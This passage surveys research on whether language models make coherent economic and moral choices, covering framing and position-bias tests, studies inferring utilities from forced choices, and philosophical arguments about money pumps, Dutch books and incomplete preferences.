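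Balancing the events cancels out the buyer's beliefs, and balancing the rounds cancels out differences between budgets. A buyer with diminishing returns then holds larger payoffs only where, on balance, they are cheaper. In the example, the pairs are 10 and 5 from round 1 and 14 and 9 from round 2. The product of their price ratios is 0.60/0.40 × 0.60/0.40 = 2.25, which is above 1, so the purchases fail the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases satisfy the condition if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns could explain them all.

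Andrews proposes a score, E, for how close a model's purchases come to satisfying the condition. The tester multiplies the larger payoff in each pair by a number between 0 and 1 and drops the pair if that payoff is no longer the larger. E is the highest number at which no violation remains. In the example, E is 9/14, or about 0.64, because multiplying the 14 by 9/14 reduces it to 9, and the second pair drops out.

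In August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of this kind on language models, and none seems to have appeared since. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes close, checking whether models' choices between pairs of portfolios fit a single utility function. But each question states the portfolios' expected returns and risks, so the model doesn't have to supply a belief of its own.

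The rule of always spending half the budget on each good would pass such a test, as it passes GARP, because the purchases would match those of someone who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and has logarithmic utility. The condition also assumes that a dollar is equally useful in any weather. A farmer who loses income in a drought might buy many claims that pay out in dry weather because she would need the money then, even if she expected rain. Echenique and Saito have a weaker condition that allows for such needs.

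## Changes of wording, order and framing that should not matter

When Chen and colleagues reversed the price labels in their budget test, GPT-3.5's purchases became much less consistent, although the budgets had not changed. This violates invariance, the rule that a rational choice should not change when only the wording, order or labels of the options change. When wording does change a choice, psychologists call it a framing effect.

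### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Respondents chose between two programmes to fight a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read a description of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| Description | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
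| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | ⅓ chance that all 600 will be saved, ⅔ chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | ⅓ chance that nobody will die, ⅔ chance that all 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so both rows describe the same choice. Either answer can be rational on its own. If the utility of no survivors is 0, someone who gives 200 survivors more than a third of the utility of 600 should take the sure option, and someone who gives them less should gamble. But no utility function based on the number of survivors favours the sure option in one row and the gamble in the other. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently had they seen the other description.

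A tester can run the same experiment on a language model by changing one feature of the description while keeping the outcomes and probabilities fixed. The tester presents each version in a new conversation and counts how often the choice changes. This count needs a baseline because a model's answers also vary at random. Suppose a model picks the sure option 70 per cent of the time under both descriptions. Its answers to the two descriptions will then differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the description has no effect. The tester therefore has to compare the choice probabilities under each description, or check how often the choice changes when the model is given the same description twice.

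### When wording carries information

Two descriptions meant to be equivalent can still give readers different information. The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. Some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will survive, just as "I have $20" doesn't rule out having more. They may likewise read "400 people will die" as at least 400. On this reading, the sure option is better when described as 200 saved than as 400 dead, so it is reasonable to accept it in the first case and refuse it in the second. A tester can remove the ambiguity by stating that 200 people will survive and 400 will die.

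A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence of their opinion. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation may be recommending it, while one who says that 10 per cent die may be advising against it. A patient who responds to this difference is using that evidence. The order of options can be evidence too, since people often list the best one first, and the labels "1" and "2" can look like a ranking. A language model that has learned these habits from human text may be responding sensibly when its answer changes with the wording, order or labels.

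Testers can avoid this problem by making the change uninformative. If they state in the prompt that a coin toss decided the order of the options, a model has no reason to favour the first. They can also use options that leave nothing to infer, such as two identical ones.

### Moral advice and the word "no"

The wording of a question can change the moral advice that a model gives. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked language models either to advise people on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a study participant would. The preprint lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit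 reasoning, they showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

Omission bias doesn't break invariance. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds this view can recommend inaction every time without contradiction. But a model that answers "no" whenever someone asks whether to act might only be favouring the word "no". To find out, a tester has to ask about the same decision in two ways. Suppose someone is wondering whether to report a colleague:

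| Adviser | "Should I report her?" | "Should I keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours action | Yes | No |
| Favours inaction | No | Yes |
| Favours the word "no" | No | No |

The first question alone can't distinguish the last two advisers. In the preprint's second study, Cheung and colleagues found that the models again favoured inaction. All except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing affected their decisions even when the physical action was the same. The 490 human participants showed no tendency to answer "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases when the dilemmas were more like everyday life.

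The wording might indicate what the person asking is inclined to do, but that should rarely affect the decision about whether to report a colleague. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the river study, which suggests that the habit is not always to answer "no".

Labels can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold, because the way those studies presented the options had influenced the answers.

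*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for options in a certain place, from selection bias, a preference for certain labels. For its main comparison, the study still gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered. Keeping the original format makes the comparison with people fairer, but leaves open whether a model responded to the moral problem or to the format.

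### Two identical portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, offered models the same thing twice. In each question, a model chose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. It had to answer with a single letter. In one set of questions, options A and B were the same portfolio, so any preference between them had to come from the label or the position. The researchers scored these answers as

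score = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model that chooses each letter half the time scores 1, one that chooses A 60 per cent of the time scores 0.8, and one that always chooses the same letter scores 0.

They tested twelve models and also checked for circular preferences and for the effect of adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Adding such a portfolio should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On this third-portfolio test, a score of 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third, and a score of 0.12 means that they changed about fifteenfold.

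| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Worse third option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
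| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Every model also favoured the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk. The models therefore responded coherently to the economic content of the options, but the way the options were presented also affected their choices. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option, and Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. Replacing the labels A and B with random ones made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letter.

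Always choosing the first of two portfolios has an economic consequence when the portfolios differ, as the paper's appendix shows. The researchers write in the main text that this bias has none, which is true when the portfolios are identical. For the appendix, they gave the seven open-weight models three kinds of pairs in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio each time.

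| Pair of portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return and a higher risk | 14% |
| Both have about the same estimated utility | 42% |

Position thus affected the model's choice a good deal when the choice was hard, but not when the answer was obvious. In a hard choice, the options are nearly equal by the model's standards, so picking the wrong one would do little harm to an investor who is about as cautious as the model. For an investor who is much more or much less cautious, one option could be far better.

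The score for identical portfolios also poorly predicts how often position decides a choice between different ones. Gemma 4 scored 0.00, yet position decided only 4 per cent of its choices between return and risk. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, but position decided 14 per cent of its choices. This is probably because Gemma 4 has much stronger preferences, by the researchers' estimates, so a difference between portfolios usually outweighs its bias towards one position.

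The high transitivity scores depend on a correction for position. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B, ln(P(A)/P(B)), are the sum of a preference for the portfolio, v, and a lean towards A, b. Swapping the portfolios reverses the preference but not the lean:

original order: v + b

swapped order: −v + b

Half the difference between the two log-odds is v, and half their sum is b. If v is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Both are positive, so the model is more likely to choose A whichever portfolio has that label. After the correction removes b, the model counts as preferring the first portfolio by 0.4. The transitivity scores are based on these corrected preferences, but an investor who asks once gets a choice that still includes the lean towards A.

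Rewording the question changed more than the lean. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's aversion to risk, β, by assuming that it values a portfolio at

return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

β varied by a factor of nearly four across the twelve models. The researchers then asked the open-weight models the same questions in a compact layout and in slightly different sentences. Gemma 4's β barely changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.00015 with the compact layout and 0.0058 with the new sentences. A chooser with these values, holding a portfolio that returns 10 per cent, would want a return of about 16, 10.1 and 13.3 per cent respectively to accept a rise in standard deviation from 20 to 30 per cent. For this model, the compact layout changed β more than switching to another company's model would have. Format also mattered in Song and colleagues' tests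 of Llama models, where one of the six formats produced over half of the violations.

Asking models to explain their reasoning first did not remove the position bias. In three of the four small models tested this way, the bias towards the first option became three to fifteen times as large. In the fourth, it reversed and grew. Preferences between portfolios also became stronger, but by less. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for treating identical portfolios differently, which raised its score on those portfolios from 0.84 to about 0.99.

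### Values inferred from forced choices

If an answer can depend on the position of an option, it is unclear what we can infer about a model's values from a large collection of such answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer values this way. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" in reply. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

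The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about all of them, so the researchers started with a random sample. They estimated the utilities, then asked mostly about pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had appeared in few questions. They repeated this several times.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows its utility to differ from one comparison to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

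P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the answers.

The researchers checked whether the utilities predicted choices that they had kept out of the calculation. A good fit to the choices used in the calculation would prove little, because scores that fit a finite set of choices are easy to find if the choices contain no circles. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by performance on the MMLU exam. More capable models also had firmer preferences and fewer circles, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In the largest models,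 less than 1 per cent of random triples were circular, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models get larger, even though developers do not set out to create them. They also trained a program to read the utilities from a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and it was more accurate for larger models.

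Position bias could explain part of this trend. As in the gamble tests, a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent once the two orders are combined. Its utilities would be unpredictable, and random variation could easily produce circular preferences. If larger models are less prone to choosing by position, all three measures will improve with size, whether or not the models' values become more coherent. But position bias can't account for the largest models' high scores, because it alone would not make their choices among outcomes predictable.

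The researchers did test other changes of presentation on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six languages, altered the punctuation, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but many preferences between close options could still reverse. Suppose a model ranks the 500 outcomes, and a rewording swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. This reverses 250 preferences, yet the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.99998.

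Some of the reported values depend on fine distinctions. To find how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to a life in another, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life in that country has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This method gave an exchange rate for GPT-4o of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to error. If a is 1, an error of 0.7 in b doubles or halves the ratio, and a smaller a would magnify the error.

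The researchers also note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They treat the forced choices as revealing a hidden preference. The difference could also be a framing effect, in which the answer depends on how the question is asked and neither answer is obviously the model's real view.

### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this claim in *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026). They argue that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence of values, because real values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and built a ladder of better and worse versions around each one. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest slump at tier 1 to the mildest at tier 7, with the original outcome at tier 4. The tiers differed in quality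 or severity, not in the number of items. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the tiers. The researchers kept 100 ladders.

They then compared every tier with 30 other outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. Suppose a model prefers the tier 3 recession to some outcome B, and the milder tier 5 recession to tier 3. It should then prefer tier 5 to B as well. If it chooses B instead, its preferences form a circle. A coherent model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome over B should therefore rise or stay level from each tier to the next:

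p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

Rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth rate is 0.48 instead, the whole series fails, because the model chose tier 5 slightly less often than tier 4. Each model produced 3,000 of these series, one for each combination of a ladder and a comparison outcome.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series passed, even though the models chose the better of two tiers on the same ladder 97 per cent of the time. The models could therefore tell which version was better, but did not reliably use that judgement when comparing a version with something else. The table shows the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on. The last column gives the share of series with a statistically significant upward trend.

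| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, off then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1%, then 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3%, then 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2%, then 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6%, then 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5%, then 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1%, then 75.8% |

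Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 substantially. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. The gains were small for Nemotron and Claude, and GLM did worse with reasoning on. Size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0 per cent of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

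A model can pass this test without responding to the tiers, although the paper does not discuss this. If a model always picks the first option, it chooses the ladder outcome in 10 of the 20 trials at every tier. Its seven rates are all 0.5, so they never fall and it passes. A flat series can also be coherent, since any recession is better than a devastating asteroid impact. A high pass rate may therefore reflect indifference to the tiers as well as coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and also unusually flat series. In all six models, fewer series had an upward trend with reasoning on, so flatter series may explain some of the gains from reasoning. They probably can't explain most of Nano's gain, because its pass rate rose by 33 percentage points while the share of its series with an upward trend fell by only 9.

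The test can also be too harsh. The researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may be practically equal, so a tiny dip may mean little. The base model GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1 per cent of the time, yet its series fitted a steadily rising curve almost perfectly. The researchers calculated its preferences from token probabilities instead of counting answers, which may have exposed dips too small to appear in 20 trials.

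With reasoning on, models passed on average 89 per cent of the time on life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that this is because the training text contains more disagreement about freedom. However, the difference is less certain than it looks, because there were only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

### How far the two findings conflict

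In both studies, the models' choices followed a pattern. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities predicted choices that had been left out of the fit. Ajayi and colleagues held back a fifth of the combinations of tier and comparison outcome, and used the rest to predict the answers for those held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, their formula gave the first a higher probability about 92 per cent of the time on average. When they shuffled the tier labels, the figure fell to 66 per cent. Answers that depended only on chance or position would not produce this result.

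The low rate of circles in one study is compatible with the frequent failures in the other. Each ladder series contains 21 pairs of tiers, and each pair can form a circle with the comparison outcome. If each of these triples had a 1 per cent chance of being circular, independently of the others, about 19 per cent of the series would contain at least one circle, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate of 20 per cent. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the triples are not independent and a series can fail without a full circle. Neighbouring tiers are also much closer in value than most pairs of random outcomes, so mistakes should be more common on the ladders.

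Both results could be explained by models ranking options reliably when they differ a lot but unreliably when they are close. This would also fit the portfolio study, in which position decided none of the choices when one option was clearly better, but 42 per cent of them when the two were about equal. If so, a model's forced choices can support the claim that it prefers less poverty to a kayak, but a claim about its exact exchange rate between lives in two countries needs much stronger evidence. These tests do not show whether such preferences are good.

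Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grew with capability across 23 models, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern across 16 combinations of model and reasoning mode. These results are hard to compare because the first study measured capability by exam scores, while the second mainly compared three sizes of GPT-5.4. The two studies also measured coherence differently. As models improve, they may become more coherent when options differ greatly but remain unreliable when options differ slightly. To settle the question, researchers would have to run both tests on the same models and report results for each order of the options separately.

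## What a failed test shows

If a language model prefers hotel A to B, B to C, and C to A, those answers alone don't show why. The model may have answered at random or misunderstood the question, and these problems need different fixes.

### Finding the cause

Each common cause predicts a different result when the tester asks again in a changed form.

| Possible cause | What the tester does next | What happens if this is the cause |
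|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeats each question many times | No stable circle remains |
| A misread question | States the options more explicitly, or asks the model to describe them before it chooses | The circle disappears |
| Different roles in different prompts | Gives the model the same role in every prompt | The circle disappears within each role |
| Conflicting preferences | Changes one feature of the options at a time | The circle persists until a particular feature changes |

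Conflicting preferences are the hardest to identify. Suppose hotel A costs $120 and is 1 km from the station, B costs $110 and is 2 km away, and C costs $100 and is 3 km away. A model that takes the closer hotel when prices differ by less than $15, and the cheaper one otherwise, will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. A tester who suspects this rule can raise C's price to $108. A then costs $12 more than C, so the model should switch to A and its choices should no longer conflict. If that happens, the tester has found a rule that explains the contradiction, and can ask whether it suits the traveller.

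*From Prompts to Posteriors* uses three kinds of Dutch book to narrow down why a model's probabilities are inconsistent. The first describes the same event in two ways, such as "the home team will win" and "the visitors will lose". A model that gives these different probabilities is responding to the description instead of the event. The second checks that a part never gets a higher probability than the whole, which requires the right order but not exact numbers. The third checks whether probabilities add up exactly. A model that fails only the third check gives matching probabilities to the same event and orders parts and wholes correctly, but gets the arithmetic wrong. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports a more basic fault in ChatGPT, which did not treat some equivalent statements as equivalent. This was enough to make a Dutch book possible.

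A model that contradicts itself when asked related questions separately may still be able to apply the rules of probability when given them together. In GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, for example, most of the contradictions disappeared when the questions were asked together. Even then, Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything it believes.

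### One model in many conversations

When two people disagree about the chance of rain, neither has contradicted themselves. Similarly, a language model that gives rain a 60 per cent chance in one conversation and a 40 per cent chance in another may not have contradicted itself if each conversation is like a separate person.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs and desires in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which would exist only within one conversation. Within a conversation, each new answer can take account of earlier ones. For example, a powerful model that has already given two incompatible events probabilities of 30 and 40 per cent can calculate that the probability of one or the other must be 70 per cent. Goldstein links this view to work by Murray Shanahan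 and colleagues, who describe a chatbot as a role-playing device with no single fixed psychology.

In practice, it may matter more who bears the loss. Suppose a second-hand shop uses a language model to negotiate prices in its online chat. The model sells a camera for $80 in one conversation and offers to buy the same camera for $90 in another. A trader who notices can make $10 each time, and the shop loses that money whether or not the two conversations count as one agent. If the model instead recommends different hotels to two travellers with different tastes, nobody loses anything. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session for a similar reason, to imitate a system that answers many users who share no context.

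Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, argues that all the exploitation schemes work only on someone who makes decisions one at a time instead of considering them together. On this view, the rules of consistency protect choosers who can't consider everything at once. A language model that answers thousands of people in separate conversations is always in this position.

### The exploitation argument

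The usual reason for calling incoherence irrational is that it can lead to a loss. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes this pattern of argument, which judges beliefs and preferences by the choices they lead to. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Someone can lead an incoherent chooser into a sure loss through a series of trades or bets that the chooser finds acceptable.
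2. This can happen in practice.
3. A rational chooser would not be open to such a loss.
4. Incoherence is therefore irrational.

Gustafsson's version doesn't need the second step to be likely. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His reason is that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whether you happen to meet an exploiter. He says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. Evidence that nobody loses money this way would therefore not refute him, but a company also can't use his argument to estimate how much a failed test will cost.

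### Foresight

The agency's trades in the original hotel example work only on a model that doesn't look ahead. A model that looks ahead can predict that if it accepts the second swap, from C to B, it will then pay to move from B back to A, which it ranks below C. It should therefore stop after paying one cent to move from A to C, which leaves it with a hotel it prefers to the one it started with.

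Gustafsson accepts this objection. He also requires that the chooser know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone with more information need not be irrational. He then describes a different series, the Upfront Money Pump, which works on a chooser with foresight. Applied to the hotels, it looks like this:

| Offer | If the model accepts | If the model refuses | What the model does |
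|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a cent to end the offers | It stays at A, a cent poorer | It gets the next offer | Accepts, because refusing would lead to B |
| Swap A for B | It moves to B | It gets the next offer | Would accept, because refusing would lead to C |
| Swap A for C | It moves to C | It stays at A for free | Would accept, because it prefers C to A |

The model pays a cent to stay at A, although it could have stayed for nothing by refusing all three offers. This assumes that it prefers A to B strongly enough to give up a cent. Gustafsson shows how to extend the series of offers until the chooser pays more than $1 million, as long as small changes in wealth don't alter the chooser's preferences.

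Gustafsson accepts that paying the cent is reasonable given the model's preferences, since the model would otherwise end up at B. He blames the preferences themselves, because they prevent the model from refusing every offer.

### Sticking to a plan

A model could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of resolute choice and rejects each as a defence of circular preferences.

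If the model keeps to the plan while still preferring to swap A for C, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If it stops preferring the swap, it avoids the loss only by giving up its circular preferences, which suggests that they were the problem. The model might instead prefer to keep to plans for their own sake. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the last offer, so preferring to keep to it is like honouring a sunk cost.

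In another version, adopting the plan makes it impossible to accept later offers. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, who can still change their minds, and adds that removing later options creates a different decision problem. But a travel company can easily write a program that blocks any second change to a booking, even if the model tries to make one. This protects the traveller's money, though it doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument that the preferences are irrational.

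### Incomplete preferences

Suppose a model advises a city on whether to build a library or a playground and prefers neither. If it is indifferent, adding $1,000 for books should make it prefer the library. If it still prefers neither, because the two projects are too different to compare, then it has no preference but is not indifferent either. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates the completeness axiom.

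A gap in the model's preferences can lead to a loss. The model starts with the library and swaps it for the playground, which it doesn't consider worse. It then swaps the playground for a library with $1,000 less for books, which it doesn't consider worse than the playground. It now has a worse version of the library it started with.

This matters for a long-standing argument in AI safety. Its proponents claim that, according to certain theorems, any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect sufficiently advanced AI systems to avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems would end up maximising expected utility.

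The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Goldstein cites as a critic, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences expected utility can represent, but it doesn't deal with losses. De Finetti's theorem concerns sure losses, but it restricts probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they aren't theorems because their conclusions depend on disputable premises.

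Thornley also describes a policy that prevents the loss, in which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. A model that follows this policy may swap the library for the playground, but will then refuse to swap the playground for the poorer library. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between those two. Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance and it can reason backwards from the last one.

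Gustafsson had considered a similar idea. He accepts that the two swaps above are a weak exploitation scheme, since the chooser can always stop at the playground. He therefore constructs a longer series in which a cautious agent with a preferential gap pays at the first offer. The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between two remaining options may take either, whatever it gave up before. He concedes that the argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they preferred to abandon it, but he sees no such requirement. He argues that once the original library is unavailable, having turned it down gives the model no reason to avoid the poorer one.

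The two positions are partly compatible, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires and Thornley what advanced AI systems will do. An AI system could follow Thornley's policy even if rationality doesn't require it, and so avoid the loss without complete preferences. But the policy requires a memory of rejected options, which a language model that starts each conversation afresh lacks unless its developer provides one.

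Some failures therefore deserve more weight than others. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences doesn't depend on completeness, so the upfront scheme can still exploit a model with a stable circle. If a model doesn't rank two options, its preferences may only be incomplete. For continuity, the axiom that rules out refusing every risk of death, however small, for a small gain, even Gustafsson offers only "almost a money-pump argument", because the exploiter collects a fixed fee but has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up.

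### What incoherence costs people

If the second step of the exploitation argument is a claim about real life, psychologists can check it. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for evidence that breaking the rules of coherence leaves people worse off.

A literature search found 107 articles on transitivity and either money pumps or Dutch books, but none showed a person being continually exploited through circular choices. It found another 1,036 on preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, yet prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, give her A in exchange for B, and then buy A back for $3, leaving her with no lottery and $2 less. Only four of the articles on preference reversals tested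 whether they cost people money.

In one of the four, the rate of reversals started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, trading did not make reversals rarer, but it cut their average cost by 39 per cent. People therefore did lose money at first, but most soon learned to avoid losses or reduce them.

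Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that framing effects harm people and found only a few negotiation studies, in which the number of deals could affect students' grades. They then asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of people whom incoherence had made poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and found only one worth closer examination, a study that used hypothetical bets. A similar experiment with real payoffs had also found that people placed bets that broke the conjunction rule, but neither study tested whether people would keep making the mistake after repeated losses.

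Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of harm from inconsistency doesn't show that it is harmless. Most researchers had never looked for such evidence. Arkes and colleagues also set a high bar by searching for continual exploitation, since a single bad trade can be expensive if it involves a house.

They also describe a study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, who estimated the accuracy of a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their estimates had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Most of the forecasting studies described earlier, by contrast, found that more coherent language models were also more accurate.

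### Sensible rules that break the axioms

Arkes and colleagues argue further that a good rule of behaviour can produce incoherent choices. One of their examples is an animal in winter that starves if its energy reserves fall to zero and can store at most 40 units. It uses one unit in each period and can feed at three patches:

| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance that a predator kills it |
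|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

Biologists calculated that when the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38 units, it survives best by choosing patch B over A, C over B, and A over C. This may be because the same two patches stay available. If C is there to fall back on when reserves run low, the animal can feed safely at A for now. B is a poorer fallback, so if the choice is between A and B, the animal has to build up its reserves earlier.

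If this is right, the table describes the options incompletely. "Feed at A with C nearby" and "feed at A with B nearby" are different options, and the preferences are no longer circular when the tester treats them separately.

An example from the economist Amartya Sen raises the same issue. A polite dinner guest takes no fruit when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. This breaks the rule that adding an option shouldn't change someone's choice between the original ones. An AI booking assistant might do the same by leaving a hotel's last wheelchair-accessible room free but booking one when two are available. Gustafsson's theory can allow such choices, because it treats two outcomes as the same only if a rational person must be indifferent between them. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so they can count as different outcomes. But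 a tester has to know about manners to see this, which supports Sen's claim that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without considering the chooser's aims and values.

People can also appear to make mistakes because they are solving a different problem from the one the tester had in mind. In a version of Wason's card task, the rule was that an employee who works on the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who took the employee's side mostly checked the cards "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off", which is logically correct. Those who took the employer's side mostly checked "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off". These cards can't reveal a violation of the rule as stated, but they can show whether an employee took a day off without earning it.

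### Too many beliefs to check

Arkes and colleagues also object that no one can be fully coherent. A person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which make 4,498,500 pairs. They estimate that checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would take more than six years. The correct figure is about 156 days, and a computer could compare that many pairs of numbers in seconds.

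But checking pairs isn't enough, as the three-party election showed. If each of the 3,000 beliefs can be true or false, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Computer scientists know of no method that checks large networks of probabilities quickly in every case. Because this limit applies to machines as well as people, no one can guarantee that everything a language model might say is coherent. This limit doesn't excuse a contradiction among three hotels, though, and most consistency tests use sets of questions small enough to check.

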